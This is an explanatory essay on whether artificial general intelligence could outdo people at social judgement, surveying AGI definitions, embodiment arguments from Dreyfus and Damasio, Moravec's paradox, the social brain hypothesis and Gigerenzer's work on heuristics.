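# Could artificial general intelligence handle social life better than people do?

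## What does it take to be good at social life, and what would AGI be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. Most discussion of AGI concerns mathematics, programming and science. Social life is harder to judge because it involves many people who react to one another and whose aims are hidden, changing and conflicting. This difficulty is called social complexity, and thinkers disagree about whether a machine could ever handle it better than people do.

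The first of two opposed claims is that human judgement is more reliable in messy social settings than any system that works by explicit reasoning, because evolution shaped it and people acquire it by living in a body among others. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) defends a version of this claim. It describes human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective" and treats the idea of a contest between human intelligence and AI as a category error.

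The rival claim is that a sufficiently general AI would surpass people socially, as AI already has in some other tasks. This claim builds on a view shared by AGI's early advocates, who saw no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes one of them, Ben Goertzel: "The human level is an arbitrary point." Goertzel was speaking of intelligence in general, and the rival claim extends his view to dealing with people.

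### One remark in a meeting

Suppose a manager announces in a tense team meeting that one member's project is going to another group. He asks her whether she can live with that. She says, "It's fine," and looks back at her laptop.

To interpret those words, he has to know the norms. In many offices nobody airs a grievance in front of the whole team, so a contented person and a furious one would both say something like this. The norms also apply to him, and in most workplaces it would be a blunder to press her about her feelings in front of everyone. This knowledge is general, and a newcomer could learn a fair amount of it from a book.

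He can't use it to work out what this particular woman feels. He has to infer that from her flat voice, her glance away, and the fact that she usually argues. Working out what others believe, want, feel or intend is mental-state reasoning, which psychologists call theory of mind.

He may correctly see that she is angry and still have no idea what she will do. She might hand the project over properly, go over his head, or start looking for another job. Predicting which she will do depends partly on things outside her mind, such as whether other firms are hiring and what her friends say to her at lunch.

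Social skill also includes influencing people. He may want her to say what is wrong, or to stay on and help with the handover. People can be good at this without being good at reading others, because a stock apology often works even when the apologiser hasn't understood the other person at all.

The last ability is keeping the relationship sound over time, which a single meeting hardly shows. The manager could win her over this afternoon with a vague promise of promotion, then damage the relationship next spring when no promotion comes. This ability takes memory, kept promises and some skill at repairing damage. It may also mean leaving her angry for a week, which would look like failure if someone measured the result that evening.

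Psychologists and AI researchers break down social ability in similar ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten human faculties that an AGI should match, including social cognition. It splits social cognition into social perception (interpreting faces, tone of voice and body language), theory of mind, and social skills (recognising norms and acting on them). The social skills include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. The paper mentions predicting behaviour only as a use of theory of mind.

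Their list has no entry for maintaining a good relationship, although cooperation comes close. The omission may be justified, because whether someone stays loyal over several years depends a great deal on what they tend to do, as well as on what they can do. A con artist, for example, has plenty of social ability but uses it to deceive people. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities, distinguish them from cognitive capabilities, and want them tested separately.

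### Better than whom, and at how much?

"Better than humans" means little unless we specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. For example, a manager who is tactful in his Rotterdam office may offend people when he moves to Osaka. This is an argument against using "human-level" as a formal definition, but AGI could still be compared with a stated group of people on a stated task, which is how most experiments proceed.

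The usual comparison is with something like the average person. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. Researchers then see where the system's score falls among the human scores. A system above the median on a faculty does better than at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile does at least as well as almost everyone in it.

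It is hard to test a person and a machine on social tasks under "the same conditions." If both work from a written transcript of a meeting, the person loses the facial expressions and tone of voice that people normally rely on. If both have to be in the room, a system that takes only text can't take part. Neither arrangement is neutral, so readers need to know the test conditions to interpret a result.

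An expert, such as a professional mediator or a therapist with thirty years of practice, sets a higher standard. But understanding people in general is different from knowing a particular person. A colleague who has sat next to someone for six years may well interpret their "it's fine" better than the mediator would.

A group may be even harder to outperform. The manager can ask his deputy what she made of the meeting, or take advice from the personnel department. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger cite studies in which groups outperformed even their most capable members, provided the members brought different perspectives and could communicate and coordinate. If groups are the right comparison, outperforming individuals one at a time is much weaker evidence than it seems that AGI would be better at social life than people are.

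The choice of comparison can change the standard enormously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might develop from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese news account of the paper, a system counts as AGI if it reaches the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks, and as ASI if it outdoes, in nearly every field, tens of thousands of experts who have worked together for ten years. Somebody could truthfully call a system anywhere between those two levels "better than humans".

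It also matters how much of social life the comparison covers. Musser distinguishes a system's level of performance from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework uses the same distinction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises the framework as grading performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and applying each grade to both narrow and general systems.

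In social matters, narrow superiority means beating people at one task, and broad superiority means beating them across social life as a whole. AI has already shown narrow superiority in the Turing test, in which a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell the human from the machine. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Passing for a person in a text conversation is a real social feat, but it doesn't show whether the model could have kept the colleague from resigning.

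Outperforming people at separate social skills is also not the same as being good at social life. One system might read faces better than people do, another might persuade better, and a third might make better forecasts, without any of them being much use to the manager. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the corresponding point about general intelligence, that the combined abilities of several systems are no evidence that any one system has them all. Even a single system that scored well on each ability separately might struggle when they conflict, as when the most persuasive thing to say now will reduce trust later.

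### What counts as AGI, and has it arrived?

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Goertzel. People still don't agree on what it means. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains.

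Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, note that "Levels of AGI" leaves out such tasks, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. They regard these choices as judgements about which abilities are worth having, and so as much political and social as technical.

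People also confuse thinking the way humans do with thinking as well as humans do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls the first human-like intelligence and the second human-level intelligence, and a system could have either without the other. So even if a machine would feel nothing on hearing "it's fine", we can still ask whether it would respond as well as the manager.

The definition of AGI can settle the social question in advance. If AGI must match people at every intellectual task, and judging people is such a task, then any AGI is by definition at least as good as people at it. Anyone who thinks no machine could be that good should then conclude that AGI is impossible. But under OpenAI's charter, a system might qualify through software, accounting and law while being very bad at getting along with people. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University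 of Sydney, similarly complains in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the charter's wording puts economic productivity above care, responsibility and social knowledge.

Whether AGI already exists is equally contested. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

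Brockman specified no definition or test, as AGI Society points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Astra's best-known result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The result is impressive, but the tasks have very little to do with other people. Half a year earlier, Burnell and colleagues had named social cognition among the areas where existing tests leave large gaps.

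So even if AGI has arrived by some definition, that isn't enough to predict how a system would handle the meeting. Experiments can show what Astra and its contemporaries do today, but judging what a future AGI could do depends partly on argument. A present system's failure counts against future ones only if its cause is likely to persist.

### The kinds of system in question

Much also depends on what sort of machine people have in mind when they say "AI".

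Symbolic AI, the older kind, best fits the idea that AI is pure logic. It applies rules of inference to facts that programmers write in. For it to deal with the meeting, a programmer would have to supply facts such as "she led the project" and rules such as "a person who loses something she values and speaks less than usual is probably upset". The system would then deduce that she is upset. Anyone can inspect the steps, but the system can't draw a conclusion about a case that no rule covers.

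Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to be useful. As Musser explains, good predictions require considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue a story after "'It's fine,' she said, and looked back at her laptop", for example, a model needs some knowledge of what people usually mean by such a remark. It learns this from many passages in which people say one thing and mean another, rather than from a rule written by a programmer.

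Reasoning models are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Given the manager's account of the meeting, such a model might list several explanations for the colleague's reply, check each against what she did earlier, and then suggest what to say to her. The steps are usually in ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that each follows strictly from the one before, as it would in a symbolic system.

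A vision-language model also takes images or video as input. A model given only the transcript has the two words and their context, while one given a recording can also use the glance at the laptop. Some systems also take tone of voice as input. These categories overlap, and the leading models of 2026 typically reason in steps and accept images as well as text. None of them grew up among other people or has sat through a tense meeting in a body of its own, and the case for human judgement starts from that difference.

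## Why might a body and an evolutionary past improve social judgement?

Three arguments make up most of the case for human judgement. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled behaviour rests on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily feelings steer people towards good choices before they have reasoned about them. The third argument is that natural selection shaped perception and group life for a very long time before anyone did algebra, so these abilities should be harder for machines to match than algebra.

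All three favour embodied judgement, which draws on perception, feeling, movement and a history of living among others. But they don't all support the same claim about the body, and people who cite them often slide between claims of very different strength:

- No system can acquire social judgement without a body.
- A system that already has social judgement can't exercise it without a body.
- A body helps, but a system can manage without one.

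Testing whether people need bodily feeling to learn social judgement takes different evidence from testing whether they need it to use that judgement. Someone who loses bodily feeling at fifty can show whether adults need it to use judgement they already have, but not whether they could have learned that judgement without it. To test that, we need people who lacked bodily feeling from birth, or machines. If a body helps but isn't necessary, we need to know how much it helps and whether more memory or more examples could make up for not having one.

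Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI can't emerge without embodiment. One of their examples is the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer depends on whose banana it is, whether the person has an allergy, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. They are right that a short description leaves most of this out. But somebody could supply these facts in words, or a camera could show them, and touching a banana doesn't reveal who owns it. Tan and Jaiswal also count interaction with a virtual environment as embodiment, so their claim doesn't require a biological body.

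### Dreyfus and the know-how that no rule captures

A good mediator often can't say how she knows that a silence has gone on too long. Her knowledge is tacit, meaning that she uses it well but can't fully put it into words or rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

Dreyfus, who taught at Berkeley and drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought all expertise was like this. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) he follows a learner driver through five stages:

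1. The novice obeys rules that take no experience to apply, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. The advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine and the manner of other people on the road. He can tell a distracted or drunk driver from one who is impatient but alert.
3. The competent driver notices so much that he has to choose a plan just to be able to ignore most of it, and he feels responsible when the plan goes wrong.
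4. The proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. The expert slows down without deciding anything.

The second stage in Dreyfus's account of skill learning already involves judging people. He claimed that no list of objective facts predicts what a pedestrian will do as well as a driver who has watched many pedestrians cross. He also thought that learners reach the later stages through emotional involvement, and that those who stay detached stop improving.

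Hubert Dreyfus had some evidence that experts don't follow rules. He and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Air Force psychologists tracked the eyes of instructor pilots and found that the pilots didn't scan their instruments in the order they taught. The chess experiment was informal and had one subject, but the two cases suggest that experts can perform well without deliberating and can be wrong about how they do it.

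Much social behaviour is unplanned. *Doing Without Representation* gives the example of people in a lift, who shuffle until they stand a certain distance apart. Their culture sets the distance, and they keep to it without knowing what it is. Dreyfus thought that this kind of behaviour involves no mental representation of a goal, and the paper questions why he insists on this. If people do represent the distance somewhere in their brains, without being able to report it, then a machine might represent it too.

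His argument about learning machines goes roughly like this:

1. Expert skill consists of responses to situations that the expert has learned to tell apart, and nobody can turn it into a complete set of rules.
2. A machine would therefore have to learn the skill from examples, and it would have to find the same situations similar that people do.
3. Any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways, and the human body determines which likenesses people notice.
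4. So a neural network without a body like ours will almost certainly fail to learn our skills.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Dreyfus thought that the body narrows the possibilities in three ways. The structure of the brain rules some out from birth. The body also affects what a learner meets early and often, such as things within reach. It also determines which outcomes feel satisfying, and so which responses the learner repeats. When the colleague said "It's fine" in the meeting, her words matched those of a contented diner, but a person who has lived through a few family quarrels will group them with a slammed door. On Dreyfus's account, people group them this way partly because of how such moments have felt.

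Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, called the odds against a disembodied network seeing the similarities we see "overwhelming", and expected such creatures to look "hopelessly stupid" to us. As an exception, he allowed that a disembodied being could master chess on an imagined board, provided it could perceive positions, act on them and find out what happened. Whether a disembodied system could handle social life therefore depends largely on whether social life is more like chess or more like a physical skill such as reaching for a cup.

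Dreyfus's predictions have done badly. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he treated speech recognition as a bodily skill and thought further progress towards a dictation machine was unlikely. Phones now take dictation from almost anyone. He was criticising computers programmed to build up a pattern from separately defined features. Modern systems succeeded by learning from examples instead, which fits his criticism of rules, but they did it without a body. Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer at MIT, was scornful of Dreyfus early on. In Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he says that whether a mechanical arm can intercept a ball is a routine technical problem, and that Merleau-Ponty can't be relevant to it.

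Language models have no up or down, no front or back and no preferred way of moving, yet they sort everyday remarks much as people do. This is most likely because they learn from text by people with bodies, who have already grouped situations, so a model can pick up the groupings (and many social norms) second-hand. Dreyfus may well be right that these groupings came from having bodies, but it doesn't follow that every learner needs a body of its own. His argument is stronger for things people rarely write down, such as how long to hold a glance.

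### Damasio and the feelings that come before reasons

Damasio's argument began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports that their intelligence, language, memory and logic stayed normal, and that they could still use their social knowledge in the laboratory. Yet people who had been successful before the injury now planned their days badly and chose unsuitable friends and partners, and many lost money, standing and family ties.

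A manager with this injury might be able to explain why he shouldn't press an angry colleague in front of the team, but press the colleague anyway.

The argument has these steps:

1. The patients have the knowledge and reasoning power that good social decisions seem to require, but they decide badly.
2. They also show and feel little emotion where other people would.
3. In healthy people, the damaged region links types of situation to the bodily states that accompanied them in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the link revives the state, which marks an option as good or bad.
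4. So good personal and social decisions depend on these "somatic markers" as well as on knowledge and logic.

The markers help by narrowing the options. Without them, Damasio thought, a person has to reason through a great many pairs of actions and outcomes, which is slow and error-prone when the future is uncertain. A marker can be a conscious gut feeling or an unconscious bias, and it can arise in two ways. In the "body loop", the heart, gut or skin really changes and the brain registers the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain bypasses the body and produces the pattern it would have registered. Damasio suspected that people use the "as if" loop more often. If so, the brain's model of the body matters most from moment to moment, and his theory supports the need for a body less strongly than its reputation suggests.

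The best-known test is the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty. The penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B, a net loss of $250, and $250 for every ten cards from C or D, a net gain of $250. The player starts without knowing these amounts or that the game ends after 100 cards.

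In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues used electrodes to measure how much healthy people and patients sweated as they played the card game. After 20 cards, and then after every 10, they stopped the game and asked the players what they knew and felt about it. Before the healthy players could say which decks were good or bad, they began to sweat when about to choose from a bad one and began to prefer the good ones. By about card 50 they all had a hunch. By card 80, according to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997), seven of the ten could explain how to win, and the other three still chose well. The patients never sweated in advance, and several kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

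*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) cast doubt on the long-standing reading of this result, that the body detects the better decks before the person consciously knows which they are. The study asked 20 students the original open-ended questions and reproduced the statistically significant results. It asked another 20 to rate every deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. At every round of questions, starting at card 20, most of this second group knew that one of the two best decks was best. Their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did, and nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice.

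"Best" here meant best judged by the player's own results so far. This standard is fairer than the original one because the bad decks look good at first. One of them pays out nine times before its first loss of $1,250.

Maia and McClelland also questioned what the sweating meant. In the original game, the bad decks had the most variable payouts. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players sweated more before choosing the good decks and still preferred them. The sweating may therefore have reflected how much a deck's payouts varied rather than how bad the deck was. Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards so that decks A and B no longer started with a winning run, and patients then did about as well as healthy players. Perhaps the patients' difficulty in the original game was in giving up decks that had won them money at first.

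Maia and McClelland accept that none of this rules out unconscious bias, because people don't always act on knowledge they can report. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis concerned the step from knowing to doing and had never depended on what players knew consciously. They said it was meant to explain the patients who knew the right decks and still chose the wrong ones. They answered the habit explanation by arguing that the signal to stop is itself emotional. This may be true, but if any signal to stop counts as a somatic marker, it is hard to think of a result that would refute the theory.

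The dispute does not undermine the clinical observation that people can keep their social knowledge and still ruin their social lives. This observation is a good reason not to infer social skill from a written test, in people or in machines. It is a weaker reason to think that machines need bodies, because the patients seem to lack a way to rank options quickly and act on the ranking. A chess program does this with a learned estimate of how good a position is. Bechara and colleagues also conceded that emotion can mislead, and that these patients decide better than healthy people on certain tasks.

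### People who lack the bodily signals

The Iowa patients had brain injuries, but their bodies could still produce the signals. A more direct test needs people whose bodies can't produce them. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and heart rate degenerate. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), a brain-imaging study, explains that this damage prevents the responses from arising. If people need a racing heart or sweating palms to judge others well, patients with this condition should struggle to do so.

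People with reduced bodily feedback mostly don't show impaired social judgement. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, compared patients with pure autonomic failure, which disrupts bodily responses such as changes in heart rate, with healthy people. They found no impairment on a gambling task, on recognising facial expressions, on theory of mind or on tests of social cognition. The patients did worse on one test, which asked them to attribute emotions. The researchers thought this test might depend more on subjective feeling, but said the result needed confirmation.

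This is strong evidence that people can exercise social judgement without live signals from the heart and skin. It doesn't show that people could acquire that judgement without those signals, because the illness begins in middle age, when patients have had decades of ordinary feeling to learn from. Heims and colleagues suggest that established habits and "as if" representations may protect them. The patients could also still move, touch things and feel their own faces.

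Studies of people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis, come closer to testing whether people must make expressions to learn to recognise them. According to one theory, we recognise an expression partly by copying it slightly and sensing what our own face is doing. If so, someone who has never been able to smile or frown should be poor at recognising those expressions. In 2010 Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto showed photographs of expressions to 37 people with the syndrome, who recognised them as accurately as the comparison group did. Some smaller studies have found mild difficulties. So people can learn to recognise posed expressions without ever making them, although everyone in these studies had an otherwise working body and grew up among other people.

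Moebius syndrome also shows how a body can help without being essential. People often mistake a paralysed face for a sign of boredom or unfriendliness, and many people with the syndrome learn to compensate with their voice and gestures. Others judge what we feel partly from our bodies, and that judgement affects how they treat us. A system that communicates only in text has to do without these cues or find a substitute.

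No human case can settle whether a body is necessary for acquiring social judgement, because everyone grows up with one. Language models show only that a learner without a body can acquire a good deal of social knowledge second-hand, from the writing of people who have bodies. They don't show whether a learner could do this if nobody had ever had a body, but that question doesn't bear on AGI.

### Moravec's paradox and the social brain

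The evolutionary argument usually starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in 4o4-ai's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that deliberate reasoning is recent and shallow. You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox* reproduces a passage in which he calls such reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older and mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

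Applied to social life, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection has shaped perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only briefly.
2. The longer selection has shaped an ability, the harder it is to engineer.
3. Primate intelligence grew largely in order to manage other minds, so selection has shaped social judgement for a long time too.
4. So machines will find social judgement especially hard to match.

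Moravec supplied the first two premises but didn't think the difficulty was permanent. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within about fifty years.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes Moravec's claim, which concerned computing resources, from the looser slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan went further in January 2026, in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and he doubts the evolutionary explanation. He thinks the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, but people don't coin sayings about them.

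Recent tests show a pattern similar to the one Moravec described. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) assembled 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive questions about images. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what an image implies but doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In a fifth of the failures, the main error was misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role, which could easily distort a social judgement.

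These figures are shares of the failures, though. On the first test, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The order of difficulty may be roughly what Moravec described, but the gap is closing.

The third premise is the social brain hypothesis. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out that apes solve quite difficult problems in laboratories, yet their daily search for food doesn't seem to demand that much intelligence. He proposed that they need it for dealing with each other. An ape in a group has to predict what rivals and allies will do from fleeting, ambiguous evidence, while they try to predict what it will do. If one animal gets better at this, the others come under pressure to improve as well.

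In 1992 the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar compared the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with the rest of the brain across about three dozen primate genera. He found that those with relatively more neocortex lived in larger groups. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp later found that primates with a larger neocortex also deceive one another more often. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social problems, such as copying a solution they had been shown.

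However, Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size better than social life does. They compared more than 140 species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters, while group size and other social measures didn't improve the prediction. Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it may take more intelligence, and it also provides more energy to run a large brain. The finding doesn't quite contradict Dunbar's, because DeCasien's team measured whole brains and he measured the neocortex. But a 2019 reanalysis by Andreas Wartel and colleagues found that results in this field depend on which data are used, so neither correlation is strong evidence. Herrmann's comparison is better evidence that people are socially specialised, whatever made primate brains grow.

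The two halves of the evolutionary argument are also hard to reconcile. Moravec reasoned that the oldest abilities are the hardest to build. Animal vision is more than 500 million years old, primates are perhaps a tenth as old, and human language is far younger. Reasoning about other people's minds should then be easier to engineer than seeing or walking, and machines did learn to hold a conversation before they could reliably clear a table. Humphrey's account poses another problem, because he called social primates "calculating beings", which is not usually how people describe social intelligence when they contrast it with a machine's.

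### Does "evolved for it" mean "near the best possible"?

Even if natural selection shaped people for social life, their social judgement need not be close to the best possible. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and accurate judgement only sometimes does that. Mistaking a neutral face for an angry one usually does little harm, while missing real anger can get someone hurt. Evolved judgement can therefore be biased and still help people leave more descendants.

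Selection also had to work within limits, because brains use a lot of energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Dunbar extended his primate trend to people and got groups of about 150. The margin of error is very wide, but if the social brain hypothesis is right, some such ceiling exists, and a machine with more memory might not share it. Our ancestors also dealt mostly face to face with people they knew, so they had no practice with anonymous email or a workforce of four thousand.

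Competition between people doesn't guarantee excellent social judgement either, even over millions of years, because selection improves liars as well as those who try to catch them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of those experiments involved strangers with little at stake, and people may do better with a spouse or an old colleague.

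An evolutionary past clearly gives people a head start. A baby learns to follow another person's gaze within about the first year of life, with no instruction and very few words, while a language model needs more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But this head start doesn't limit what a learner that needs more time and data could eventually achieve.

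## When does intuition beat calculation?

More data and computing power don't always produce a better judgement. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has collected many cases in which a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information, predicts better than an elaborate model. If people rely on good heuristics in social life, they might do better than a machine because they ignore so much of the information available to them.

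People can follow a heuristic without knowing it. A fielder running to catch a high ball keeps his eyes on it and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. He gets to where the ball lands without calculating its path from its speed, spin and the wind.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a rule called take-the-best, which picks the higher of two things on some measure. Suppose the manager from the tense meeting wants to guess which of two colleagues is likelier to resign. Under take-the-best he would:

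1. Rank the clues he knows by how often each has been right in past comparisons where it told two people apart.
2. Go down the list until he reaches a clue that applies to one colleague and not the other, such as having turned down a training course.
3. Pick the colleague that this clue points to and ignore the remaining clues.

In tests on 20 sets of data, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard method that gives every clue a weight and adds them up. The tests covered questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression did better only on the data that researchers had used to set its weights.

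Take-the-best also did better than a small neural network and several other learning methods at guessing which of two cities was larger. In an earlier comparison, the complex methods did better once they had plenty of training data, but some of the test cities were also in that training data. The competing models and their data sets were all tiny compared with today's AI systems and their training data.

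### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. Imagine many managers who use the same method to learn from past cases, but who have each seen a different set of cases. They all then predict the same new case. On average,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the managers' average prediction and the true average outcome for cases of this kind. Variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average prediction because the managers learned from different cases. Noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

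To derive the formula, we write the error as (*m* − *P*) + (*P* − *p*) + *e*, where *m* is the true average outcome, *P* is the managers' average prediction, *p* is one manager's prediction, and *e* is the random part of the outcome. Squaring this gives the squares of the three parts plus cross terms. The cross terms average zero because *P* − *p* and *e* each average zero and are independent. The averages of the three squares are the bias squared, the variance and the noise.

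Suppose a firm wants to predict how many months people stay after losing a project. A simple rule uses only their length of service, and has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1. A flexible model uses twenty facts about each person. It can represent more complicated patterns, so its squared bias is only 1, but it has many weights to estimate, so its variance is 60/*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases. Noise is the same for both, so we can ignore it.

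The rule's error is 4 + 1 = 5, and the model's is 1 + 60/*n*, so the model does worse when *n* is below 15.

| Past cases | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |

Neither intuition nor calculation is better in itself. Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits the environment it is used in. They expect simple rules to do best when cases are few and outcomes are noisy, and take-the-best also does well when the clues largely repeat one another. But a simple rule can lose even on a problem that seems to suit it. In an artificial environment they built, take-the-best had no bias but still lost to a more demanding version of the rule, because take-the-best had higher variance.

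### The stable-world principle

From this work, Gigerenzer draws a general lesson about AI that he calls the stable-world principle. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he says that algorithms are excellent at well-defined games such as chess and Go and in other situations that don't change. Human intelligence, he says, evolved to cope with uncertainty, where nobody knows all the possible outcomes or how likely they are. According to the publisher's summary of his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, people are often the greatest source of uncertainty. Social life would then be among the worst places to rely on a complex algorithm.

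The invented example shows why change matters. Suppose the firm has 500 records, but only ten date from after it let everyone work from home. If it fits the flexible model to those ten, the variance is high and the simple rule does better. If it uses all 500, the variance is low, but most of the records show how people behaved when they came in every day, which adds bias. Gigerenzer therefore wants forecasters to test models on populations that differ from the training data, as well as on fresh cases from the same population.

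His favourite example is Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* compared it with a rule that repeats the most recent figure, and the rule was more accurate. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, the algorithm couldn't detect why people were searching. Someone who types "flu symptoms" may be ill, or may just have watched the news. Google revised the algorithm several times and closed the service in 2015.

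The flu case is weaker evidence against big data than it looks. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with slightly old official figures gave better results than either alone. The searches contained useful information, and Google's mistake was to leave out the latest official count.

The principle also depends on what counts as stable. The notes to an interview with Gigerenzer on El Podcast give chess and translation as examples of where AI works. But translation is very different from chess, because languages change, speakers are ambiguous, and no rulebook defines a correct answer. If translation was counted as stable only after machines became good at it, the principle can't be used to predict what machines will fail at. The blogger performativebafflement, in *human relevances last gasp*, objects that Gigerenzer's book came out in 2022 and didn't account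 for even the language models that existed then.

Some parts of social life are more stable than others. People have been embarrassed by public criticism for as long as anyone has written about it, while the etiquette of video calls is a few years old. If the stable-world principle applies to each part separately, AI should do well on lasting norms and common emotions, and badly on how a particular person will react to something new.

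### Customers who stop buying

One of the better tests of a simple rule about people comes from marketing. Customers seldom tell a shop that they have left, so managers have to infer it. Many use the hiatus rule, which treats customers as lost after a set number of months without a purchase.

In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested the rule against the Pareto/NBD model. The model assumes that each customer buys at random times, at their own rate, until they drop out at an unobserved time. It uses the customer's number of purchases and the date of the latest one to calculate the probability that they are still active.

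At a clothing retailer, the managers' nine-month rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. At an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and at an online CD shop, which used a six-month rule, both methods scored 77%. The rules also did at least as well as the model at identifying the best future customers. The model was better only at forecasting the purchases of the whole customer base.

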